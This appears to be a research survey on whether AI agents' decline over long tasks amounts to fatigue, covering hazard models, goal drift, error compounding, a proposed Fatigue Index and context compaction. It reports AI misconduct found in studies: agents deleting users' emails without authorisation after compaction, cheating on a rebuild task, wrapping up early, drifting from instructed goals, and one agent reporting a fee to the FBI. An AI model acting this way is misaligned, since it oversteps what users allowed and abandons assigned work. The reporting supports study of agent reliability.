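Here t is the length of the task and H is the 50% horizon. The hazard stays constant if the shape k is 1, rises with t if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. For example, each doubling of t raises the hazard by about 41% if k is 1.5 and lowers it by about 24% if k is 0.6. The table gives the success rates for an agent with a two-hour horizon.

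| Shape k | 15-minute task | 2-hour task | 4-hour task | 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (rising hazard) | 97% | 50% | 14% | 0.4% |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 92% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 0.6 (falling hazard) | 82% | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| 0.37 (hazard falling faster) | 73% | 50% | 41% | 31% |

An agent that got tired as it worked would be very reliable on short tasks but would fail at almost all long ones. If two agents have the same horizon, the one with the lower k does worse on short tasks and better on long ones.

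### From a constant hazard to a falling one

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing per minute of a task, with the task's length measured by the time a person would need. The 50% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This would happen if a long task were a chain of small steps and failing any step meant failing the task.

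A constant hazard model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute it works, fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

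People didn't fit the model as well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted the formula to METR's data with k free to vary. The next month Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because k came out significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone wasn't enough, since adding an adjustable number always improves the fit. k was about 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.37, the formula gives people a 22% success rate at 12 hours, in line with the data. Newer models had longer horizons than older ones, but k barely changed.

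On this reading, an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second, the opposite of what we would expect if it were tiring. This effect is even stronger in people, although they do tire.

The formula is least reliable for very short and very long tasks. With a two-hour horizon and a k of 0.6, an agent would reach 99% success only on tasks that take people about six seconds or less. With a constant hazard, the limit would be 1.7 minutes. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability.

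### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

The curve's points for one hour and four hours come from different tasks, and the hours are how long a person would need, so the curve doesn't follow any agent through time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while for longer tasks difficulty rises steadily with length. Human time is therefore an uneven measure of difficulty for AI, which distorts the shape of any survival curve fitted to it.

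Pooling tasks of different difficulty also makes the hazard appear to fall, even when it is constant within every task. This would happen, for example, if half of all tasks were easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half were hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent chance of failing in the latest hour |
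|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% | 42% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 23% |
| 3 hours | 77% | 2% | 39% | 13% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 10% |

The apparent hazard falls from 42% to 10% because failures quickly remove the hard tasks, leaving mostly easy ones among the successes. Ord warned of this effect in a footnote to the 2025 paper. METR's data contain both hard and easy tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

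Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that measuring the curve more precisely can't solve the problem. Under a standard model of how tasks differ, a fitted k is only a lower limit on the true shape parameter within each task, so a fitted value of 0.6 could come from tasks whose hazard falls, stays constant or rises.

Running the same task more than once shows whether the hazard rises during a task. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind, because both require two hours without a failure. This is true of easy and hard tasks alike, so it is also true of a mixture of them. In the example above, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 45% of the time, which matches the average success rate on two-hour tasks. If the hazard rose during a task, the two short runs would be more likely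 to both succeed than the long run would be to succeed.

Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs. No model showed a clearly falling hazard. In the older of two data sets, all five leading models showed a rising hazard. In the newer set, nine of ten leading models showed a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao included only the tasks that METR had timed people doing.

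The test still assumes that a four-hour task is just a longer version of a one-hour task. If longer tasks are more complicated from the start, agents will fail at them more often without getting worse as they work. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found signs of this. Across ten models, average success fell from 76% on short tasks to about 52% on very long ones. For one model, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent had finished the first part of the task rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. These runs ended too early for fatigue to explain the failures.

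Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) partly does this, using families of tasks that require more and more steps.

### How a vending machine business collapses

Another approach is to follow single runs from beginning to end. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It emailed suppliers, set prices and sent a second agent to restock the machine. Runs lasted up to 2,000 messages and usually processed about 25 million tokens, but the agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens at a time and had to rely on saved notes for anything older.

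Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that collapsed.

Most collapses began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to restock on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. It could have waited a few hours. Instead, in one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini began typing its tool requests in the wrong format and didn't make a working one for about 1,300 messages. Agents rarely recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up, but more than 800 messages later it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock, and it began selling again.

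These agents worked normally until one mistake, then went badly wrong, whereas a tired person usually gets worse gradually, with more lapses each hour. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, similarly reports that runs tend to end either well or in disaster, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict what triggers the disaster.

Backlund and Petersson also checked whether the collapses happened when the agent's 30,000-token memory filled up. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the memory was full after 51 days on average and sales stopped after 102. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, sales stopped after 8 days, long before the memory filled on day 32. Across nine models, the correlation between when the memory filled and when sales stopped was only 0.167, and the researchers concluded that a growing context can't be the whole explanation.

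The correlation depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose average and worst results are identical, as if it had run only once. Without it, the same figures give a correlation of 0.81. Even this wouldn't show that a full context causes collapse, because the researchers counted both events in simulated days, and a model that did little each day would tend to reach both late. The better evidence against this explanation is that sales often stopped weeks after the context had reached its full size. Context still had some effect, since GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history.

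These models are old, but in *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which agents manage a network of vending machines, four of five agents did worse than a simple program that restocked by fixed rules.

### Losing sight of the goal

An agent can also work competently towards the wrong goal. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested it in a simulation of stock trading. In the hardest version, an agent whose real goal was to reduce carbon emissions had to pursue profit for a while, then return to that goal and sell its polluting stocks.

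The agents drifted more the longer they had pursued profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents failed to sell the old stocks more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

The original instruction was by then far back in the context, which could have weakened its effect. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most agents drifted much less. They then restored the phase but replaced the agents' own replies with random strings. The agents drifted more when there were more of these replies, because they copied the nonsense instead of doing their job. The main cause therefore seems to be that agents imitate their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically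 significant.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested newer models in the same simulation, with profit as the goal and messages urging the agents to care about emissions instead. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. But when the researchers gave the models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them take over, some, including Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across all the experiments.

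The models that took over had done none of the earlier work and went wrong because of what they read, not because of fatigue. Similarly, a person who takes over a tired colleague's shift may be misled by the colleague's notes without being tired.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the same effect with errors. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn the model got a word and had to add its number to a running total. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its steps are independent, it has an even chance of a perfect record after

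ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p) steps

If accuracy per step stays constant, the chance of a perfect record falls to about half after 69 steps at 99% accuracy and after 693 steps at 99.9%. The models did worse than this because their accuracy on each turn fell as the turns went on. For Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, the chance of a perfect record fell below half within 15 turns.

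To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' histories. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, as long-context degradation would predict, and it fell further as they inserted more errors. Larger models were no less vulnerable, but earlier mistakes had little effect on models that reasoned before each answer. In a separate test, GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, carried out 432.

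*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* also reports a decline within runs, with average accuracy per step falling from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last. The first error usually came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it, so part of the decline may consist of steps that were wrong only because an earlier one was. The models were also mostly small or old. One of the larger ones, Qwen2.5-72B, succeeded on 87% of 8-step chains but only 13% of 16-step chains. If the risk of failure at each step had stayed constant, it would have succeeded on about 76% of the 16-step chains.

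The hazard can rise without anything wearing out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model in which an error first contaminates a run and only later makes it fail. Suppose that at each step a sound run has a 3% chance of contamination, a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing, and runs never recover. The hazard is zero at the first step. It reaches 1.1% after 10 steps, when about a fifth of the surviving runs are contaminated, and 2.5% after 50, when about half are. It rises because hidden errors build up, even though the agent is no more likely to make a new error at step 50 than at step 1.

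If the agent never repairs a contaminated run, 11% of runs survive 100 steps, compared with 68% if it has a 30% chance of repairing the run at each step. In the coding runs that the paper reviews, failures mostly began early and became visible late.

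## Is long-context degradation a form of fatigue?

An agent that gets worse late in a long job behaves in some ways like a tired person. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for calling this fatigue in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*. They define cognitive fatigue in a language model as a gradual loss of coherence and reliability while it writes, and they measure it with a Fatigue Index.

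### The Fatigue Index

The index combines three signals that a program can calculate while the model is writing. The first is how much of the attention weight in the model's last layer still goes to the first 64 tokens of the prompt. The second is the entropy of the next token, which is low when one token is much more likely than the rest and high when many are about equally likely. The third is drift. At every token, the model calculates a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and drift is the distance between the current list and the one at the end of the prompt.

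Each signal becomes a number from 0 (healthy) to 1, and the index is a weighted sum:

Fatigue Index = 0.40 × lost attention + 0.35 × abnormal entropy + 0.25 × drift

Lost attention is 1 minus the prompt's share of the attention weight. Entropy adds nothing if it is between 3.8 and 5.0. If it is below 3.8, it adds the shortfall divided by 3.8. Drift is measured as a fraction of a fixed maximum.

If the prompt gets half of the attention weight, the entropy is 3.04 and the drift is 40% of the maximum, the signals are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and the index is 0.20 + 0.07 + 0.10 = 0.37. An alarm turns on when the index rises above 0.50 and turns off when it falls below 0.40.

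Marwah and colleagues studied nine open models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They report in their abstract that the index predicts "task degradation" with an AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a random bad output scores higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detailed results give about 0.98 for one model, OPT-2.7B, on one set of questions. But the "bad" outputs there were the most repetitive quarter, in which at least 60% of the tokens repeated earlier phrases. They didn't test in detail whether the index predicts wrong answers.

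A model that is stuck repeating a phrase is almost certain of its next token, so low entropy and repetition are nearly the same thing. Entropy alone reached an AUROC of 0.954, and the other signals added little. Lost attention alone scored 0.31, which is worse than guessing, but it has the largest weight in the index because Marwah and colleagues think it best reflects whether a model is following its instructions.

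They fixed the weights after a small trial run, which kept them from tuning the index to the results, but nobody knows whether the same weights suit other models. The healthy range for entropy has a similar problem, since all nine models had an average entropy below 3.8. *Chatsparent* (Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026), a demonstration of the index for chatbot users, sets the healthy range at 1.5 to 3.0 for Falcon-7B-Instruct, one of the nine. It therefore counts an entropy of 2.5 as healthy, though the other paper counts it as a sign of fatigue.

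The largest chat model, Llama-2-13B-Chat, had very low entropy because it kept producing stock refusals in grammatical English. The researchers call this "safety fatigue", but a model trained to refuse may have done so from the start.

Marwah and colleagues also list five axioms for any measure of this kind. For example, the score must rise when attention to the prompt falls, stay between 0 and 1, and not jump when the signals barely change. They call these design requirements, not laws they have verified. A good detector of almost any fault would meet them, so they don't help establish that this fault is fatigue. The researchers describe the term as "an intentional analogy" and don't claim that models experience anything.

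### What would count as fatigue?

Exertion usually brings on fatigue, rest relieves it, and people feel it. Theories of human fatigue add that it responds to incentives and regulates how much effort people put in. A state can count as fatigue without meeting all these criteria, since a person can be sleepy without having worked, but the fewer it meets, the less we explain by calling it fatigue.

| Criterion | People | Language models with fixed weights |
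|---|---|---|
| Exertion causes it | Yes, and hard work does more than easy work of the same length | Text alone can cause the decline, without any earlier work |
| It grows with time | Yes | It can grow with the amount of text or the number of steps, but not with time |
| It carries over to other tasks | Yes after a long day, doubtful after a few minutes | Only through the text in the context |
| Rest relieves it | Yes | A pause does nothing, but changing the text can help |
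| Incentives reduce it | Often | Instructions to persist or ignore old material help little |
| It regulates effort | Probably | Possibly |
| It is felt | Yes | No good evidence |

### Work or text?

Marwah and colleagues' own experiments provide evidence against the label "fatigue". They kept a question and its supporting evidence the same but added neutral filler to lengthen the context from 192 tokens to 1,446. With the longer context, attention to the prompt was close to zero from the start of the model's output, and entropy and drift varied more. The model had received a longer text but had not done a long stretch of work.

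Part of this effect is arithmetic. If a model spread its attention evenly, 64 prompt tokens would get 33% of the weight in a context of 192 tokens and 4% in a context of 1,446. Lost attention would rise from 0.67 to 0.96, which would add about 0.12 to the index regardless of what the model wrote.

The timing is also unlike that of human fatigue, which doesn't set in after a few words. On average, the index rose sharply within the first five tokens and then levelled off towards 0.94. The researchers limited outputs to 120 tokens, or about 90 words.

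A transformer does about the same amount of calculation for a token of filler as for a token of a difficult proof, so if calculation caused the decline, two contexts of the same length would do equal harm. But in Liu's secret-code experiments, neutral filler harmed one model far less than rival codes that took up the same space. This is evidence against calling the decline fatigue on the grounds that processing filler is work.

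Liu also found that one model's performance losses stayed near zero until the true statement's share of attention, in the parts of the network that normally focused on it, had fallen to about 0.35. Below that, they rose steeply. Liu measured attention differently from Marwah and colleagues, so their numbers aren't comparable, but a drop in attention, which the Fatigue Index counts as fatigue, can apparently occur while the model still answers correctly.

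Declines that follow a model's own work are better candidates for fatigue. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) gives an example from the n-back task, the letter-matching task in the six-hour glutamate experiment. One model, told to compare each letter with the one two steps back, gradually drifted towards the easier task of comparing it with the previous one, as a tired person might.

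But the researchers could also produce the drift without having the model do the work, by filling its record with answers that fitted the easier rule. The more of these answers the record contained, the more the model followed that rule. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, inserted errors also lowered accuracy at a given turn. They contrast this with people, who usually get better at a simple task with practice. Imitation of earlier answers explains both results without any loss of capacity.

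### Time, carry-over and rest

People become more likely to make errors the longer they work. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) models a worker as a climber who has to start again after every slip, and whose chance of slipping changes with time on the task. Elapsed time does not affect the chance of error in a model with fixed weights.

Some kinds of failure, but not all, can be more common in longer runs. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 914 cases in which a programming agent had failed because of its edits. One kind of incoherent failure occurred in 63.7% of the longest quarter of runs and 21.7% of the shortest quarter. Harder problems probably lead to longer runs, so length may not be the cause of the difference. In about 10 to 11% of cases, whether the run was short or long, the agent found a correct fix and then spoiled it by continuing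 to edit.

After hours of hard letter tasks, people were less willing to do an unrelated session on an exercise bike. A model's decline carries over to a new task only if the old text is still in the context. An instance that starts the task with a clean context doesn't show the decline, but a different model given the old record can pick it up, as happened with the drifting stock traders.

Rest also differs, because a pause leaves a model's context unchanged. *Chatsparent* tested several ways to lower the Fatigue Index during writing, including one that rebuilt the context every 50 tokens from the prompt and the latest 128 tokens. On a single question, the index fell from 0.36 to 0.34. The model could write at most 120 tokens, so the reset removed nothing it had written and hardly tested the effect of clearing old work.

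Another method adjusted the temperature to keep entropy near 2.8 and lowered the index to 0.31. That result is almost guaranteed, because 2.8 is within the index's healthy range. Marwah and colleagues reported the index and the running time for this question, but not whether the answers improved.

### Incentives, effort and feeling

A reward can restore much of a tired person's performance. Developers can't reward a model in ordinary use, so the closest substitute is asking it to try harder. Telling search agents to keep going made almost no difference to how often they gave up. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) found only marginal gains from telling models to forget outdated information or concentrate on the latest. These instructions aren't rewards, so the reward criterion may not apply to models.

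There is also evidence that models regulate effort. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models wrote fewer reasoning tokens on the same problems when the context contained extra material. The researchers inspected the reasoning on 500 mathematics problems and found no sign that the models had misunderstood the question. Qwen3-32B, for example, wrote briefly that the added text was irrelevant and moved on.

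A tired person may also understand a problem but put less effort into it. However, the model had not worked on anything beforehand, so its shorter reasoning can't be a response to exertion. It may reflect patterns in training, for instance if long documents often came with short answers. The paper gives good evidence that context affects effort, but doesn't show that the reduced effort protects the model from anything or saves effort for something better, as fatigue does for people according to some theories.

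There is even less reason to think that a model feels the decline. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models how long their own tasks would take. Their estimates were four to seven times too long, and they often predicted minutes for tasks that took seconds. Estimates made afterwards could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. This suggests that models don't keep track of how long they have been working, but it doesn't rule out fatigue, because people can feel tired without knowing the time.

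*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) goes further and claims that models cannot notice changes in their own performance. That is probably too strong, because search agents sometimes described an answer as uncertain before giving it, though doubting an answer is different from feeling tired. People can feel tired while performing steadily, so even a reliable measure of a model's performance wouldn't settle whether it feels anything.

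### The matched-length test

The best way to tell these explanations apart is to ask a model the same new question after contexts that are equally long but record different amounts of work.

| Context before the question | If work tires the model | If length alone does harm | If competing text does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | No loss | Loss | Little or no loss |
| Easy work on another subject, all correct | Small loss | Same loss | Little or no loss |
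| Hard work on another subject, all correct | Large loss | Same loss | Little or no loss |
| Outdated versions of the facts in the question, with no work | No loss | Same loss | Large loss |

The earlier work has to be correct, or the model might copy its own mistakes. It should also be about another subject, so that its content doesn't compete with the new question. To measure willingness as well as ability, researchers could record how much reasoning the model did and how often it gave up.

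A stricter test would compare a model that did the work with a new instance given an identical copy of the context. The result is already known for a model with fixed weights, because identical contexts give identical probabilities, apart from rounding. But this alone doesn't refute the fatigue account, because an exact copy of a tired person's brain would be tired too, although the copy had never worked. A supporter can say that the context is the model's equivalent of a bodily state, and that copying it copies the fatigue.

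That reply is fair, and the question is then what puts the context into that state. Calling the degradation fatigue would have some support if hard work did more harm than easy work or neutral text of equal length, but very little if the most harm came from outdated facts that the model had only read.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* tested models on the same sequence of operations, such as updating account balances, presented one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all in one prompt. If a model succeeds 80% of the time at one length, the measured rates of decline imply the following success rates at twice that length.

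| How the operations arrived | Success at twice the length |
|---|---|
| One per turn, full history | 72% |
| One per turn, shortened history | 67% |
| All in one prompt | 73% |

The single-prompt runs started from a lower level, but performance fell at about the same rate as in the multi-turn runs, so a long session doesn't seem necessary for the decline. The paper attributes the decline to the number of dependent steps, not the length of the context. However, shortening the history may have removed information the models needed, so the poor result in those runs doesn't prove that long contexts are harmless. Every condition also included the same operations, so the experiment varied how the work was presented but not the amount of work.

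Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, explain why a longer job can fail more often without anything like fatigue. It offers more chances to make a mistake, and it may contain harder steps. Earlier work can also make later work harder, and fatigue would be one example of this. To isolate that effect, they propose testing each stage separately, multiplying the success rates, and comparing the result with success on the whole job:

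horizon residual = ln(expected success ÷ observed success)

In one example, an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time when it starts each one from a clean state, so it should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41 ÷ 0.10), or about 1.41. A residual of zero would mean that ordinary accumulation of mistakes explains the whole decline.

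Even a large residual can have causes outside the agent. In Peng and colleagues' ChainSWE, agents fixed a series of bugs in the same code. They fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In 318 of 663 later failures, the same system had been able to fix the bug when it started from correct code. A rested programmer would also struggle with the damaged code.

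Another experiment comes closer to comparing contexts of the same length. Models played repeated games in which they could cooperate, and cooperation declined. When researchers replaced the visible history with an equally long, invented record of cooperation, much of the cooperation returned. The history's content affected the models' behavior even though its length and the time they had been playing stayed the same.

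### Interference and overloaded working memory

Psychologists call it proactive interference when old information disrupts the recall of something newer. Someone who has changed their password several times may type an old one, even after a full night's sleep.

Wang and Sun adapted a test of this effect for language models. They gave models a stream of updates to the values of up to 46 items, such as a current tool or type of landscape, and then asked for the latest value of each. This should have been easy, since each correct value was the last one given for its item. But as the number of updates per item rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell by roughly the same amount with every doubling. At first, models tended to return values from just before the correct one. With more updates, they returned much older values, and eventually values that had never appeared.

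This interference also affects people, but Wang and Sun cite evidence that human recall stops getting much worse after a certain point. One explanation is that people actively detach an old value from an item when they learn a new one. A transformer keeps both values in its context and has to give the new one enough weight when it computes the answer.

Larger models degraded less, but the size of the context window made no significant difference. This fits the view that how well a model separates competing information matters more than how much text it can accept.

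Wang and Sun compare this ability to working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and use at one time. In one experiment they kept the input length and number of updates constant and changed only how many items the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to track two items, but its accuracy fell below 5% with 46. Making each value longer also lowered accuracy, and every model scored below 40% with ten words per value.

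The fixed-length result is good evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. It's weaker evidence for interference in particular, because the old values were present in every condition. The conditions differed in how much the model had to retrieve, which fits an overloaded working memory more directly.

The comparison with working memory also suggests that fatigue is the wrong analogy. Even a well-rested person can't track 46 changing values in their head. A model that fails when its context contains too many competing items seems more like that person than like a tired one.

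Neither description covers every case. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that performance fell even when the added text was blank space, which contained nothing to compete with the facts. In one example, the model had to work out x3 from the statements that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, it correctly gave x2 as 100, then listed the value of x2 as missing.

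Llama-3.1-8B could copy 970 of 1,000 questions exactly from contexts of 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on those questions was 24.2% lower than in short contexts. Having the model copy out the relevant facts and answer from a new, shorter prompt helped a lot. On one set of mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of added essays, this method raised another small model's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%.

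These results are consistent with an effect of length on reasoning, although Liu's criticism of hidden tokens applies to some of Du and colleagues' other tests. The scores of larger commercial models fell less, and Gemini's scores on the mathematics problems rose when the researchers added blank space. An effect of length wouldn't support the fatigue account anyway, because blank space involves even less work than neutral text.

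### Same role, same mechanism or metaphor?

Functionalist philosophers hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it, what it does and what ends it. On this view, a machine without a brain could be fatigued if one of its states played the role that fatigue plays in people.

Whether long-context degradation plays that role depends on how loosely we describe the role. If it is "something builds up during a task, makes the work go worse and can be cleared away", then long-context degradation qualifies, but so does clutter on a desk. Clutter slows anyone who sits at that desk, and the person who made it can work normally at another one, whereas a tired person would still be tired there.

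A model's decline over a long context resembles the effect of clutter on a worker more than it resembles fatigue. It affects any instance that receives the same text, and it disappears when the same model receives a different text. A supporter of the copied-brain argument can answer that an instance consists of its weights and its context, so changing the context produces a different worker. That position is consistent, but it makes every document a user pastes in part of the worker's body, which implies that a misleading document would make the model ill.

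Other philosophers require fatigue to have the same mechanism, not just the same role. As far as anyone can tell, long-context degradation doesn't meet this requirement, since dividing up attention weights has little in common with a build-up of glutamate or sleep pressure. But researchers haven't established how human fatigue works, so the comparison can't be exact. Interference is a better candidate for a shared mechanism. In both people and models, similar memories or tokens compete to determine the answer, although people seem better at discarding old ones.

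The remaining position is that "fatigue" is only a metaphor. Marwah and colleagues come closest to this view, since they chose the term for ease of interpretation. A metaphor can still be useful if it leads people to expect the right things. Calling a model tired may prompt a user to check its late work more carefully, which is sensible. But it may also lead them to take a break before continuing in the same session, which won't help, or to assume that a long but easy text is safe, though it can do a lot of harm if it is full of outdated figures.

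The evidence strongly favours the view that long-context degradation in models with fixed weights is not fatigue. The most secure reason is that, because of how these models compute, elapsed time and past work affect them only through the context. Interference is the best-supported description when a model has to find or update information, but many of the controlled tests used small models or artificial tasks, and newer models do much better at retrieval. Copying earlier errors explains some declines in long runs better than interference does. It is still unclear how much length alone affects reasoning in the strongest models.

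The case for a functional analogue of fatigue is strongest where models reduce their effort. The word "fatigue" would be worth reconsidering if, in contexts of equal length, models reasoned less about an unrelated question after a record of hard, correct work than after easy work or neutral text. The case would also be stronger for a model that kept learning during use, because its work could change its weights and affect what it did in every later context.

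## Does a fresh context do for a model what rest does for a person?

A pause doesn't help a model that has got worse during a long job, so developers change the text in its context. They can do this in several ways, each with a drawback.

### What each method keeps and loses

Clearing old tool results is the simplest method. It replaces them with a short placeholder but keeps a record of the calls. It doesn't require another run of the model, and the agent can usually call the tool again. Losing the results matters if the source has since changed, or if the call is slow or expensive.

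In compaction, when the context reaches a set length, the harness asks the model to summarise the session, deletes the earlier text and continues from the summary. Some harnesses keep more than the summary. The one in *RECAP* (2026) also keeps the original task prompt and the agent's latest action with its result. A summary usually preserves the goal, the main conclusions and the next steps, but tends to lose exact wording, minor figures and the reasons for earlier decisions.

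Written notes survive the end of a session, but they contain only what the agent wrote down. Subagents are separate instances that each do part of the job in their own context and return a report. This keeps the main agent's context short, but it can't see the searches and false starts behind each report. In a full context reset, the harness clears the context and starts a fresh instance from its standing instructions and a handoff document.

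Isabella He's *Context engineering* (2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's developers, shows some of these losses. An agent had to compare eight organisms used in ageing research, each described in a document of about 41,000 tokens. Without context management, its context grew to 335,000 tokens, 96% of them file contents. With compaction, a 2,783-token summary replaced the documents, and the agent wrote its comparison from a context of under 6,000 tokens.

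The tutorial then checked the summary for six details. The summary contained all three that were central to the task, such as the typical lifespan of a laboratory worm, but none of the three obscure figures from appendix tables. The check only looked for a number or word anywhere in the summary, so some matches could be accidental. To test notes, the tutorial had an agent read four of the eight documents and save about 3,000 tokens of findings. A new session with the notes read only the other four, while one without them had to read all eight.

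Anthropic reports that clearing old tool results improved performance by 29% on its own set of search tasks, and that combining this with saved notes improved it by 39%. Anthropic ran these tests on a product it sells, and it doesn't describe the tasks.

### Context anxiety

In 2026 Anthropic published an engineer's account of getting Claude models to build whole applications without help. Models lost coherence as the context filled, and some also showed context anxiety, a tendency to wrap up early when they believed the context was nearly full. This tendency was so strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that compaction wasn't enough, so the harness had to reset the context between sessions and pass on a structured handoff describing the state of the work and the next steps. Resets solved the problem, but they used more time and tokens and made the harness more complicated.

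Anthropic says compaction falls short because it doesn't provide a "clean slate". A summary of a long session still shows the model that it is deep into one, which may be enough to trigger the anxiety. Sonnet 4.5 also had a built-in feature that tracked its remaining tokens, but Anthropic doesn't link this feature to the anxiety.

Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped showing the behaviour, so the engineer dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into short stages. The coding agent building a music production program then worked coherently for more than two hours.

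This is one engineer's experience, and the account includes no results for the same model doing the same jobs with and without resets. The harness also changed along with the models. If the account is right, though, the need for resets came largely from a tendency of one model that its successor didn't have, whereas people can't lose the need for sleep in this way.

### What compaction costs

Independent tests suggest that compaction often does little harm to an agent's performance on a task but more to its compliance with the rules for doing it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long jobs such as replicating machine-learning papers and rebuilding a program from its behaviour. They varied the context length that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about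 a million tokens, scored about the same throughout. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on replicating papers when compaction came at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it came at 260,000 or later.

No method clearly beat having the model summarise its own work, including one that also saved the full history to a file. When a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on replicating papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6's hardly changed. The researchers used only a few tasks and ran each configuration twice, so they could have missed smaller effects.

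They think scores held up because the agents' work was in files, which an agent can read again after compaction. But in the program-rebuilding job, the first message set three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The harness replaced that message at the first compaction, so a rule stayed in context only if the summary repeated it.

| Compactions so far | Rules missing from the summary, out of 3 | Rules missing if every compaction lost 31% of those left |
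|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1.93 | 2.92 |
| 15 | 2.41 | 2.99 |
| 30 | 2.65 | 3.00 |

The rules disappeared more slowly than a constant rate of loss would predict, probably because some models restate them much more reliably than others. Of the three rules, summaries by Opus 4.6 left out about half a rule on average, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

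The missing rules didn't cause cheating in these runs, because the agents that cheated started before the first compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show the harm more directly in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but told it not to act until the user said so. The harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted message then prompted the agent to continue but didn't authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

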